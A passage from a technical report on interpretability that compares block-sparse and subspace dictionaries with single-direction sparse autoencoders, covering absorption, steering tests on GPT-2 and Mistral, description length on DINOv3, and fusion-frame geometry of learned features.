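| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The modified SMixAE drops the leaky ReLU and selects blocks separately for each input, which makes it much like a vanilla BSF.

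The score measures whether a single unit captures the whole feature, so a dictionary that covered a circle with many separate directions could reconstruct every activation well and still score poorly. The data also follow exactly the model that BSFs assume, so the test shows that block dictionaries work when that model holds, but not whether it holds for a trained network.

A similar test gave less favourable results. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained Grassmannian BSFs with 256 three-dimensional blocks on 128 such features and got an average $R^2$ of 0.77. A sparse autoencoder with the same number of parameters scored 0.36. When they grouped its directions after training by which ones were active together, the score rose to 0.65, closing about 70% of the gap. On data in which some features tended to occur together, the grouped score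 fell to 0.59, while the BSF's stayed at 0.77.

Part of the BSF's shortfall came from features that split between two blocks, which happened even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. With eight active blocks instead of four, no feature stayed in one block. The two halves of a split feature were nearly perpendicular, each holding some of the feature's dimensions, rather than tiling the shape as directions do. Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked how such pairs form during training but say they do not fully understand why.

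A rule called *Tournament Top-K* reduced the splitting. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any that overlaps too much with one already accepted. The share of well-recovered shapes rose from 77% to 90%. Of the methods here, this rule comes closest to controlling the overlap between blocks, but it only stops similar blocks from being active together. Two blocks that compete for the same feature become more alike during training, because each has to reconstruct the whole feature alone. The rule therefore can't replace a packing condition.

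Block size also matters. Dalili and Mahdavi gave SASA four active blocks of eight, or 32 coordinates in total, and tested it on the synthetic data where a TopK dictionary limited to 32 active directions explained only 47% of the variance of 16-dimensional features. SASA explained 83% for those features and 98% for eight-dimensional ones, which fit its blocks exactly. But it explained only 92% for one-dimensional features, compared with nearly 100% for the TopK dictionary. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried four ways of mixing block sizes, the obvious remedy, but all failed because features settled early in blocks of the wrong size and stayed there.

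### Why a mixture cannot represent a sum

The MFA's low score follows from its weights. Take an activation $u + v$, where $u$ is a point in the weekday plane, $v$ is a point in the month plane, the planes are perpendicular, and both vectors have length 1. Suppose one region of the MFA describes weekdays and another describes months, both centred at the origin. The weekday region can account for $u$ at most, and the month region for $v$ at most. Since the weights add up to 1, the reconstruction is at best

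$$R\,u + (1-R)\,v ,$$

and no value of $R$ gives $u + v$. Equal weights halve both contributions, while a weight of 1 on either region loses the other feature entirely. The weights express uncertainty about which region produced the activation, so they cannot say that two features are present at once.

An MFA could still represent the sum by devoting a region to the combination of weekday and month. This works for a few common combinations, but there are more than ten million ways to choose four features out of 128. Fel and colleagues kept the MFA's learned subspaces but replaced the average with a joint least-squares fit over several of them, which raised the score from 0.38 to 0.88. The learned subspaces were therefore useful, but averaging was the wrong way to combine them for this data.

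Sums of local subspaces also describe real activations fairly well. Dalili and Mahdavi divided GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters and found the 16 main directions of variation in each. Projecting new activations onto the combined span of up to 16 of these local subspaces captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for the best fixed set of 256 directions. The local method should have some advantage because it uses directions selected for each input.

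The MFA scores poorly on sums but does well on practical tests with language models. Shafran and colleagues report that it often steers a model's output better than SAE features. On tasks that involve locating where a model stores a given piece of information, it beat a strong supervised method in five of eight cases. The steering result provides little evidence about subspaces, however, because the steering moved activations towards the centre of a region, which is a single point. It supports dividing activations into regions more than it supports giving each region several dimensions.

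### Description length on an image model

With real activations there is no known answer to compare with, and reconstruction error cannot decide between dictionaries, since it falls whenever blocks get larger, more numerous or more active. Fel and colleagues turned to *minimum description length*, which counts the bits needed to transmit an activation up to a fixed error. They applied it to DINOv3, a vision model whose activations describe patches of an image. The total has four parts:

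$$L(x) = \log_2 \binom{G}{s} + L(z) + L(r) + \frac{L(D)}{N} .$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which $s$ of the $G$ blocks are active. The second is the number needed for their coordinates, about $\frac12 \log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits for a coordinate of variance $\sigma^2$ when the allowed error is $\delta$. The third is the number needed to encode the residual $r$ that the blocks leave unexplained, and the last is the number needed to describe the dictionary, divided by the number of activations $N$.

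To choose the allowed error, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and fed them to fixed linear classifiers. Image classification and segmentation barely got worse until the rounding removed about 20% of the variance. Depth estimation tolerated only about 10%.

Blocks save the most bits in the first term, which identifies the active elements. Identifying 20 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 179 bits. If the same dictionary were split into 24,576 separate directions with 120 active, identifying them would take about 1,089 bits. Larger blocks also leave a smaller residual but require more coordinates, so the total number of bits is lowest at some intermediate block size.

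Across 288 trained dictionaries, Fel and colleagues found that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions. The Grassmannian BSF did best with two to four dimensions per block, and the best size fell as the number of blocks grew. The vanilla BSF did best with one to three, so single directions were sometimes as good as larger blocks. Description length changed little near the best sizes, and Fel and colleagues trust only the general trend.

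The method favours blocks in two ways. The first term treats every set of active units as equally likely, but the directions that cover one feature tend to be active in regular patterns. A code that used those patterns would need fewer bits for a dictionary of directions. The comparison also holds $G$ and $s$ fixed while $b$ grows, so a dictionary of larger blocks has more directions and more active coordinates. The bit count includes both increases, but it does not isolate the effect of grouping.

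### How many dimensions the blocks use

A block may use fewer dimensions than it has. Fel and colleagues measured the stable rank of each block's coordinates on the patches where it was active. The average settled between two and four, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. They conclude that features in DINOv3 are roughly three-dimensional on average.

Their other measurements suggest a less tidy picture. A block with a few strong directions and many weak ones still has a low stable rank. Fel and colleagues also computed an effective rank, which takes the whole spectrum into account. For 16-dimensional blocks in the vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs, it was 60% to 66% of the maximum, or about ten dimensions. In the group-lasso BSF it was only about 17%, or fewer than three. The average block in the first two designs therefore had most of its variance in a few directions but spread the rest over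 many more. Whether those weaker directions belong to the same feature, to other features or to noise is not clear from the ranks alone. (For a curved feature, stable rank is also not a count of the coordinates needed to locate a point.)

### Results on language models

Dalili and Mahdavi made the most careful comparison on a language model, using GPT-2 Small. They trained SASA and three dictionaries of single directions on the same 300 million tokens. Every dictionary had 24,576 directions, with about 120 active at a time. SASA's directions formed 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active at a time. The match was not perfect, because only SASA used normalised activations.

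Some of the tests measure *absorption*. A dictionary might have a direction for words that begin with S, but leave it inactive on "snake" because a direction for snakes already includes that information. The first direction then looks like a detector for the letter but has unpredictable gaps. Mean absorption measures how much of a feature other units carry when its main units don't fully represent it. Full absorption counts cases in which the main units are completely inactive. Dalili and Mahdavi tested first letters and ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months, countries and colours.

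They also tested whether the units that detect a family can be used to predict which member is present, such as which weekday (*member prediction*). A classifier received the coordinates of one SASA block or of up to six single directions. In the last test, a language model described when a unit is active and then used the description to predict the unit's activity on new text. The table compares SASA with the best of the three other dictionaries on each measure. Lower is better for absorption, and higher is better for the rest.

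| Measure | Best dictionary of directions | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption, mean | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| First-letter absorption, full | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Family absorption, mean | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Family absorption, full | 25.0% | 10.9% |
| Member prediction | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretation | 88.4% | 83.2% |

SASA reduces absorption by about half or more, and its blocks are much more informative about family members. Its reconstruction seems only slightly worse, but it loses about four times as much of the model's predictive performance as the baseline does (1.3% compared with 0.3%).

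Some of the gains come from how the tests define a unit. In the family tests, a unit is a whole block of six directions for SASA but a single direction for the other dictionaries, so SASA's units can more easily cover a family without gaps. The first-letter test scores single coordinates for every method, but all six coordinates of an active block are normally nonzero. A letter's main coordinate therefore counts as active whenever its block is active, which makes full absorption rarer almost by construction. Mean absorption is less affected.

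The member prediction test considered only units that were active on at least half of a family's examples. A direction that responds only to Tuesdays would normally be excluded, although it identifies the day perfectly. The test therefore shows that SASA's family detectors carry more information about the member than single-direction family detectors do, but not that the other dictionaries lack this information. Allowing up to 24 directions instead of six narrowed the gap from 17 points to 8, with SASA at 94.8%.

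The results also depend on the settings. With 60 active directions instead of 120, one of the other dictionaries had slightly lower first-letter absorption than SASA. SASA's advantage on families persisted at all three dictionary sizes and every sparsity level tested, but it was negligible with 49,152 directions and 240 active (58.1% compared with 58.6%). When Dalili and Mahdavi cut the block size from six to two at the original settings, mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best result without blocks, while first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. This would be expected if families need several dimensions and first letters do not, but larger blocks would cover families better in any case.

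For Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with a dictionary published by other researchers. SASA had half as many directions, was trained on half as many tokens and used 80 active coordinates instead of 285. It still preserved slightly more of the model's predictions (95.1% compared with 94.1%) and had lower mean first-letter absorption (25.9% compared with 66.1%). The published dictionary used an ℓ1 penalty, which shrinks coefficients and harms reconstruction, so SASA's better reconstruction may come more from its selection rule than from its blocks. In the GPT-2 experiments, absorption also tended to rise with the number of active directions, so SASA's lower absorption is hard to attribute to blocks alone.

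Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that subspaces may also need less training data. A dictionary that tiles a feature needs examples for each of its directions, while a few examples in varied positions can reveal a subspace. Needing less data would save time, since producing activations with Mistral took about 25 times as long as training SASA on them. The matched comparison did not test this advantage because it gave every method the same amount of data.

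### Steering months and weekdays

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether SASA's blocks affect what Mistral writes. Their prompts repeated a sentence and stopped before the name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". For months and for weekdays, they chose the block that best detected the names and removed its eight-dimensional subspace from the activation at the first mention. The probability that the next word was a month name fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, and the probability that it was a weekday name fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not change these probabilities, and removing another block's subspace changed them by at most about two percentage points.

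For the opposite experiment, they replaced the first name with an unrelated noun and added a vector from the block at that position.

| Next-word probability | No steering | Vector added | Double strength | Double strength, best control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month names | 5.6% | 34.6% | 78.7% | 7.2% |
| Weekday names | 5.0% | 52.0% | 80.1% | 11.3% |

The controls were vectors of the same length, taken from other blocks or pointing in random directions. The effect also appeared in new sentences. In prompts written for weekdays, the month vector raised the probability of month names from 0.6% to 56.8%.

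These experiments show that the blocks affect the model's output, but they are only weak evidence about whether the features need several dimensions. The added vector was an average over many names, so it was a single direction. The test measured the total probability of all months or all weekdays and did not depend on moving from one day to another within the block. A single weekday direction from an ordinary dictionary might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include one. The removal test used the whole subspace, but almost half of the original probability remained, so the model must hold some of the information elsewhere.

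### A block for time in general

A block can hold more than one feature. Engels and colleagues found separate circles in GPT-2 for the days, the months and the years, but one of SASA's blocks, Group 1473, responds to all three and to the seasons. Each kind of time word occupies a different region of the block's six-dimensional subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar block in Mistral for cities, countries and continents, and one in GPT-2 for sports, championships and awards.

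The selection rule plausibly explains such mergers. A token is rarely both a weekday and a month, so one block can represent both without conflict, and using it counts as one selection either way. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw the same merging in synthetic data, where a single block sometimes held up to three unrelated line segments. A shared block is also harder to describe in a sentence, which may explain SASA's lower interpretation score. That test considered only the length of each block's contribution, not its position within the block.

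Group 1473 provides little support for a month circle inside the block. Dalili and Mahdavi obtained their ring of months by fitting a projection that moved each month's average position towards its place on a calendar circle. With six dimensions for twelve points, such a fit can produce a fairly good ring even from an unrelated arrangement. The result for Mistral is stronger, because the average positions of the months inside its dominant month block formed a complete ring in calendar order. However, the feature was not confined to one block. Of eight blocks selected for their response to month names, two accounted for 67% of the activity.

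### What counts as an equal budget

Selecting one block gives a dictionary $b$ coordinates, while selecting one direction gives it one, so a fair comparison depends on what the researcher holds equal. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) compares 4,096 single directions with 1,024 blocks of four and lets each method select 64 units. The dictionaries are the same size, but the block dictionary can have up to 256 active coordinates and the direction dictionary only 64. Dalili and Mahdavi held the number of active coordinates equal, so SASA could select 20 units and the other dictionaries 120.

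With ideal encoders, the choice to match the dictionaries by number of units or by number of coordinates determines which can reconstruct better. If the number of units is equal, a block dictionary can include every direction that a dictionary of directions selects, and it has coordinates left over. If the number of coordinates is equal, a dictionary of directions can select the same directions as the blocks, or any better combination. SASA's worse reconstruction on GPT-2 is therefore expected even if the model's features do occupy subspaces. Likewise, better reconstruction by blocks at an equal number of units would not show that the features occupy subspaces.

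The same problem affects other measures. Fel and colleagues tested how well a single unit detects an image class in DINOv3, and blocks beat single directions at every sparsity level. But they used the labels to fit the best direction inside each block, which can't be done for a single direction.

It would be fairer to compare blocks with groups of directions formed from an ordinary dictionary after training, since these groups are also multi-dimensional. On Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic data, blocks still did moderately better than such groups. Their results on trained vision models were more mixed. They had little success recovering shapes by grouping directions, but most features were also spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

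### Whether blocks suit language

Fel and colleagues tested their own designs on vision models and suspect that block sparsity would suit language or video poorly if applied directly. They reason that every dictionary is based on an assumption about how activations arise. If features are nested, overlap or unfold over time, a list of separate blocks could be as wrong as a list of separate directions. Group 1473 fits this concern because weekdays are a kind of time expression, and a single layer of blocks needs either one block for time or several for its subdivisions. Shafran and colleagues found something similar with MFAs, where neighbouring regions covered related meanings and together formed a broader concept.

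Work since June 2026 has mostly moved further from text. Jerpelea and Ananthram used vision models, and *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* studies models that predict driving scenes. The closest work to language is *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, which studies models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. It reports that BSFs capture the geometry of these models better than single directions, and that they recover features for language, perception, the robot's own position and progress through a task. Many of these quantities, such as how far a gripper is open, vary continuously and in a few dimensions, as lighting does in images. The success of BSFs on such quantities is weak evidence about text, where the documented shapes mostly represent calendars, numbers,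 colours and similar scales, and where it is still unclear how many other features have more than one dimension.

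## Whether learned features form tight or evenly packed arrangements

A dictionary of subspaces can describe activations well even if its subspaces are badly arranged. Training does not directly reward even coverage or wide angles between blocks, so the success of block dictionaries is at most evidence that features occupy subspaces. Testing whether those subspaces form a tight or evenly packed arrangement requires measuring the angles between them.

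### Angles between learned subspaces

None of the sources consulted for this report measure the fusion frame operator of a subspace dictionary trained on a real model, or the principal angles between every pair of its blocks, though such measurements may have been published elsewhere. Both would take little computation because they require only the decoder.

In the closest measurement, which uses synthetic data, Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that ended up splitting one feature between them. The overlap within a pair first rose to about twice the random baseline, then fell until the two blocks were almost perpendicular. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that each block learns only from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other. Wide angles between blocks can therefore appear because a dictionary has split one feature, so they do not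 prove that the network's own features are far apart.

Fel and colleagues expect, but do not show, that trained networks keep jointly active subspaces from overlapping much, because shared directions cause interference. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) used labelled objects in images to guide what each block learns. Their loss has no term for the angles between blocks. Their main comparison uses 75 blocks in 768 dimensions, where blocks of up to ten dimensions could all be perpendicular, so there is no packing problem to solve.

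Most published angles between subspaces in language models don't show whether the subspaces are tight or evenly packed. Feucht and colleagues compared the 16-dimensional subspaces that hold the same variable in different tasks, such as the answer to a month question and to a weekday question. Around layers 16 to 20 of Llama, the average cosine was well above that of 1,000 random pairs. This overlap is a sign that the tasks share mechanisms, so there is no reason to expect training to remove it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes transformers that were trained on data with known factors and represent those factors in perpendicular subspaces. The dimensions of perpendicular subspaces can add up to at most $d$, so this result does not show how a network arranges subspaces whose dimensions add up to more than $d$.

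Large angles are also typical between randomly chosen subspaces of a high-dimensional space. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), random low-rank subspaces of a space with about 4,000 dimensions had a mean principal angle of 88.7 degrees. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports a median angle near 90 degrees for subspaces spanned by 100 randomly chosen, rarely active dictionary directions at different layers of Gemma 2 2B.

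### The cross-talk floor for single directions

There is much more evidence about lines. The idea that networks learn near-optimal frames goes back to the toy models of 2022, whose features were independent and equally frequent. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that when later researchers made the frequencies unequal, only the directions of the more frequent features resembled an equiangular tight frame. They also report that when researchers used separate matrices for storing and reading, the overlaps were small and averaged zero, as they are for random vectors. Equiangular tight frames appear in the last layer of some classifiers trained for a very long time, but those directions represent output classes, not features inside the network.

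Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, tested published dictionaries. Take $n$ unit vectors $w_i$ with frame operator $S = \sum_i w_i w_i^\top$, and suppose that a researcher may read feature $i$ with any vector whose inner product with $w_i$ is 1. The smallest possible sum of squared leaks from the other features is then

$$\frac{1}{h_i} - 1, \qquad h_i = w_i^\top S^{-1} w_i .$$

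The number $h_i$ is the *leverage* of feature $i$. It is 1 if the feature can be read without any leak, and it falls as other directions crowd the same part of the space. The leverages always add up to $d$, so the average leak is smallest when they all equal $d/n$. In that case the average is the square of the Welch bound. Dividing the actual average by this floor gives the ratio

$$R = \frac{d}{n(n-d)}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{h_i} - n\right) \geq 1 .$$

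Borobia and colleagues calculated $R$ for 40 released matrices from five model families. Twenty-four were decoders of sparse autoencoders, and the other 16 held the vectors that the neurons of a small language model add to the residual stream. The last column below gives the spread of the leverages (their standard deviation divided by their mean).

| Set of directions | $R$ | Spread of leverage |
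|---|---|---|
| 7 random sets of matching shapes | 1.0000 to 1.0005 | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| 10 dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 | 0.060 to 0.078 |
| 40 released matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 | 0.090 to 0.469 |

Every released matrix was further from the floor than the random set of the same shape, so a ratio near 1 is not evidence of learning. The excess varied more with depth than with dictionary size. In Qwen3-8B it was 20% at layer 17 and 2% at the last layer, while making a Pythia dictionary sixteen times wider barely changed it.

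The middle row shows that most of the excess comes from what the model has learned. EleutherAI, a research group, trained dictionaries by the same recipe on ten layers of SmolLM2-135M and of a copy with random weights. The copy's dictionaries were close to the floor, so fitting a dictionary adds only a little unevenness. The trained model's dictionaries were further from the floor at all ten layers. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

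Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks of their own, most with twice as many features as dimensions. Training with a loss that raises errors to the fourth power gave better arrangements than random vectors. In 50 dimensions, $R$ was 1.0006, compared with 1.0187 for random vectors, and every feature remained linearly readable with up to four features active, compared with three. In 400 dimensions, the limits were ten for trained vectors and eight for random ones. With the ordinary squared error, however, $R$ was between 18 and 33, because some features received very short vectors. Whether training produces a near-optimal frame therefore depends on the loss as well as on the features.

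### What the ratio leaves open

Unit vectors that form a tight frame have equal leverages, so a set with a ratio above 1 is not tight. By this test, none of the 40 matrices is a tight frame once its vectors are scaled to length 1. But the ratio does not measure how far from tight they are. In an example original to this report, take the unit vectors $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and $(\cos\theta, -\sin\theta)$, each twice. All four leverages are $1/2$, so $R = 1$ for any $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, although the coverage is uneven unless $\theta$ is 45 degrees. The best readout corrects for the uneven coverage, and it does the same for random vectors. With 4.5 vectors per dimension, the lowest density among the 40 matrices, a random set covers its best-covered direction nearly eight times as heavily as its worst-covered one and still has a ratio of almost exactly 1.

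The result also does not carry over to subspaces, because a dictionary may tile some with more directions than others. If $n_g$ directions are spread evenly within subspace $g$, they add $\frac{n_g}{b} P_g$ to the frame operator, so the number of directions acts as a weight. Suppose one plane has 16 directions and a perpendicular plane has four. This arrangement of the planes is optimal, but the leverages are $1/8$ and $1/2$, and $R$ is 1.45, a larger excess than in any of the 40 matrices. Dictionaries that use more directions for common features would look uneven for this reason alone, whereas a model with random weights has no learned features to tile.

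Dead entries, which never activate, are a further problem because they change the leverage of every other direction without affecting the reconstruction, as Borobia and colleagues point out.

### A dictionary for a vision model

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 directions on the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv2, a vision model. They compared the angles between these directions with those between random vectors and those in a numerically optimised packing of lines. The learned directions started out random and became more coherent during training, moving away from the packing. Most pairs still overlapped little, but some directions formed tight clusters. The singular values of the dictionary also fell steeply, so the directions covered some parts of the space far more heavily than others.

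Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. In a packing of lines, this is the worst possible overlap because opposite vectors lie on the same line. But the dictionary allows only nonnegative coefficients, so it needs two entries to represent both directions along a line. These pairs therefore reflect the dictionary's format more than crowding in the model.

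The training method may also have contributed to the clusters. To make the dictionary stable, Fel and colleagues required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which could draw directions towards regions where activations are common. They suggest that uneven variance is responsible, because a dictionary reduces its squared error most by placing more directions where the activations vary most. Either effect would make coverage uneven even if the model's own features were evenly arranged.

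### Why correlated features cluster

The argument for wide angles assumes that interference is noise. Prieto and colleagues, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that interference can help when features are correlated. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always occurred together and a network had one dimension for both. It could give each word the same vector of length 0.71. Half of the reading for "Christmas" would then come from "Christmas" itself and half from interference from "December", and together they would add up to the correct value.

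The general argument uses an autoencoder that stores $n$ features in $d$ dimensions and reads each one with the vector that stores it. If the feature values are so strongly correlated that they vary in only $d$ independent ways, the best linear solution reconstructs them exactly. With values measured from their averages, the total leak into feature $i$ must therefore be

$$\sum_{j\neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j = \left(1 - \|w_i\|^2\right) f_i ,$$

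which supplies exactly the part of the signal that a vector shorter than 1 leaves out. The squared lengths of all the vectors add up to $d$, compared with about $n$ if every vector had length 1. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore favours this solution.

In the same solution, $\sum_i w_i w_i^\top = I_d$, so the vectors form a tight frame with bound 1 regardless of how much related features cluster. Rescaling every vector to length 1, as Borobia and colleagues did with the dictionaries, generally destroys this tightness. A result about tightness is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the lengths or weights used.

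To test the idea on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia and trained autoencoders with a ReLU to compress these lists. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay during training restored them. The autoencoder reconstructed "Beatles", a rarer word, very poorly when it was the only word present, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction.

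Word frequency also affects how features are arranged. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered at least half the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words reached that level only with the ReLU. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. One network can contain both well-separated and clustered features, and a single average over all pairs would hide the difference.

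These features are individual words that are either present or absent. For subspaces, interference is helpful only when the position in one subspace helps predict the position in the other, so occurring together is not enough. Features that often occur together could therefore have directions that are closer together if they are one-dimensional, while planes stay apart.

The evidence on hierarchy is weaker. Prieto and colleagues mention it only when reviewing earlier work on how language models represent categories and their members. Hierarchy could still produce clusters. If a dictionary's entry for each dog breed combined a shared dog direction with an equally strong direction for the breed, any two of these entries would overlap by $1/2$, even though the underlying directions were all perpendicular.

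In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between how often two dictionary entries were active together and how similar their directions were. They add that some positive relation may follow automatically from reconstructing activations with a linear decoder. However, only eight entries could be active at a time, and entries that tile one feature tend to exclude each other. Closely related entries may therefore rarely be active together, which would weaken the correlation.

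Counting each value of a feature as a separate unit can also create apparent evidence of a tight arrangement. Twelve months evenly spaced on a circle form a tight frame for their plane because of their symmetry, although neighbouring months overlap by 0.87. Prieto and colleagues note that such circles also appear in networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), where no two numbers are correlated in the data. They attribute this to the network's need for the sine and cosine of an angle. In both cases the evenly spaced items are values of one feature, so their spacing is no evidence about how several features share the space.

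### The random baseline for subspaces

The comparison with random codes extends to subspaces. This report's own calculation uses the shape of the dictionary that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT-2, which has $G = 4{,}096$ blocks of $b = 6$ dimensions in a space of $d = 768$ dimensions. Two random subspaces of this size have an expected overlap of $b^2/d = 36/768 = 0.0469$. (*Keep It CALM* (2026), on unsafe content in image generators, uses the same baseline divided by $b$.) The lowest possible average overlap, which a tight fusion frame attains, is $(6 \times 23{,}808)/(768 \times 4{,}095) = 0.0454$. Random subspaces are only about 3% above this minimum, so an average overlap that close to it would not be evidence of learning. The relative gap is roughly $d/(Gb-d)$, so it shrinks as the dictionary grows. For the Mistral dictionary, with 4,096 blocks of eight dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional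 space, it is 14%.

Other measurements better distinguish such arrangements from random subspaces. For a tight arrangement of the GPT-2 shape, the eigenvalues of $S$ are all 32, but for random subspaces they would range from about 22 to 44. The separation between the closest pair of subspaces differs even more.

| Quantity, for the GPT-2 shape | Best possible | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 0.0454 | 0.0469 |
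| Smallest and largest eigenvalue of $S$ | 32 and 32 | about 22 and 44 |
| Largest cosine between any two blocks | 0.087 or more | about 0.28 |

The average overlap is still useful if it is compared with random subspaces instead of the floor. It covers 8.4 million pairs, so it would vary by only a few millionths between random sets. A learned average clearly below 0.0469 would be evidence of unusually even coverage, and one clearly above it, of clustering or uneven coverage.

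### What a sound test would need

A test should first remove dead blocks and any directions that a block barely uses, then compute an orthonormal basis for each remaining block. Otherwise, these directions or an arbitrary choice of columns would be mistaken for feature geometry. The test should then report all the eigenvalues of $S$, once with equal weights and once with each block weighted by its variance. It should also report the full distribution of principal angles, because the eigenvalues and the average overlap cannot rule out a few nearly identical blocks.

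Several controls would help to explain the result:

- Random subspaces with the same number and dimensions show what chance produces.
- A dictionary trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of the model shows what the training procedure adds.
- A dictionary trained on random data with the same covariance as the activations shows how much unevenness follows from uneven variance alone.
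- Synthetic activations built from known subspaces, some evenly arranged and some clustered, show whether the dictionary preserves the true angles. The split pairs found by Jerpelea and Ananthram are a reason to doubt it.
- Repeated training with new seeds and resampled data shows which angles are stable. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) describes a similar check by resampling for subspaces associated with a model's behaviours.

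The test should also compare related pairs of features with unrelated pairs, because the combined distribution could look random even if the two groups differ.

### Fusion frames that engineers impose

Fusion frames already appear in work on transformers, but in that work engineers choose the subspaces. *FrameQuant* (Adepu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses them to compress a trained model's weights to about two bits each. It converts each weight matrix into its coefficients in a tight fusion frame, rounds them, and converts them back. Because the frame has more coefficients than the space has dimensions, part of the rounding error averages out. In a small example with added noise, using 1.5 times as many coefficients as dimensions reduced the squared error by 33%, and using twice as many reduced it by 50%. Rounding disturbs each coefficient separately, much like noise in a sensor network,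 so the robustness results fit this use better than activations.

In *Fine-Tuning of Transformer models with Frames*, Adepu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to adapt a trained model to a new task. They write the change to a weight matrix as $P_m C P_n^\top$, up to a scale factor, where $P_m$ and $P_n$ contain the bases of two fixed tight fusion frames. They train only a small number of entries in $C$. For Llama-2-7B, storing the change takes 1.28 MB, compared with 67.1 MB for a standard low-rank method.

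An algorithm generates these frames from the layer's dimensions alone, so a trained model and an untrained one of the same size would get identical frames. Good performance shows that tight fusion frames are convenient coordinates for storing or changing weights, but it is not evidence that the model's features occupy those subspaces or any other tight arrangement.

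## What a subspace leaves out of a curved feature

Even knowing every angle between subspaces would not tell us how a feature's values are arranged within its own subspace. The projection $P_g$ determines the subspace that contains the values of feature $g$, but not which points in it the network uses. For example, a circle, a filled disc and two unrelated one-dimensional features can all span the same plane.

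### Three shapes in one plane

Three different distributions can span the same plane through the origin: a circle of radius 1 with every angle equally likely, an evenly filled disc of radius 1.41, and two independent coordinates that each range evenly from −1.22 to 1.22. All three have mean zero and a variance of $1/2$ in every direction within the plane. They have the same projection and covariance matrices, so tightness, principal angles and stable rank are the same for all three.

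On the circle only the angle varies, so neither coordinate is a feature by itself, but the square's two coordinates vary independently, and a separate direction describes each without loss. The separability index of Engels and colleagues distinguishes the shapes because it depends on the whole distribution. It is zero for the square and about 0.21 bits for the disc, compared with 1.95 bits for the seven days of the week.

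Even the full distribution can be ambiguous. If a text can express a weekday more or less strongly, the points vary in radius and fill a disc instead of a circle. The radius might represent a second property or only how strongly the text expresses the weekday, and we need labelled inputs or interventions to tell which.

### Circles that miss the origin

A circle does not have to be centred at the origin. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors and the centre $c$ is perpendicular to both, the points

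$$x(\theta) = c + r\,(\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; v)$$

lie in a flat plane, but they span three linear dimensions. A plane that misses the origin is an *affine* subspace. A fusion frame cannot contain one, because every projection $P_g$ maps zero to zero, so it has to treat this circle as a three-dimensional feature. Bhalla and colleagues do include an offset in their model, but they require it to lie in the span of the feature's basis vectors, so their dimension count already covers it. The extra dimension reduces capacity. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 2,048 mutually perpendicular centred circles, but only 1,365 with offsets.

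Subtracting the average activation, a common step before training a dictionary, removes little of the offset $c$ when the feature is rare. If the feature is present in a fraction $p$ of inputs, its offset contributes only $pc$ to the average, so $(1-p)c$ remains whenever the feature is active, which is 99% of the offset for a feature present in 1% of inputs.

An offset can also cause a dictionary whose blocks are too small to lose part of the circle. The feature's mean squared length is $\|c\|^2$ along the offset and $r^2/2$ along each axis of the circle. Once $\|c\|$ exceeds $0.71r$, a two-dimensional block that minimises squared error keeps the offset and only one axis of the circle. Tuesday and Sunday could then project to the same point. The offset is useful because it can show that some weekday is present. Engels and colleagues found cones with intensity in the first component and the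 circle in the next two, which suggests that a weekday block needs at least three dimensions.

### Harmonics and the curve detectors

A closed curve can also bend out of its plane. Any smooth closed curve centred at the origin is a sum of *harmonics*, and if it has $H$ frequencies it can take the form

$$x(\theta) = \sum_{\omega=1}^{H} \big(a_\omega \cos\omega\theta + b_\omega \sin\omega\theta\big) .$$

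$\theta$ still locates every point, so the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. But each frequency has its own two vectors, so the curve can span $2H$ dimensions. As $\theta$ goes around once, the harmonic $\omega$ goes $\omega$ times around a loop in its own plane.

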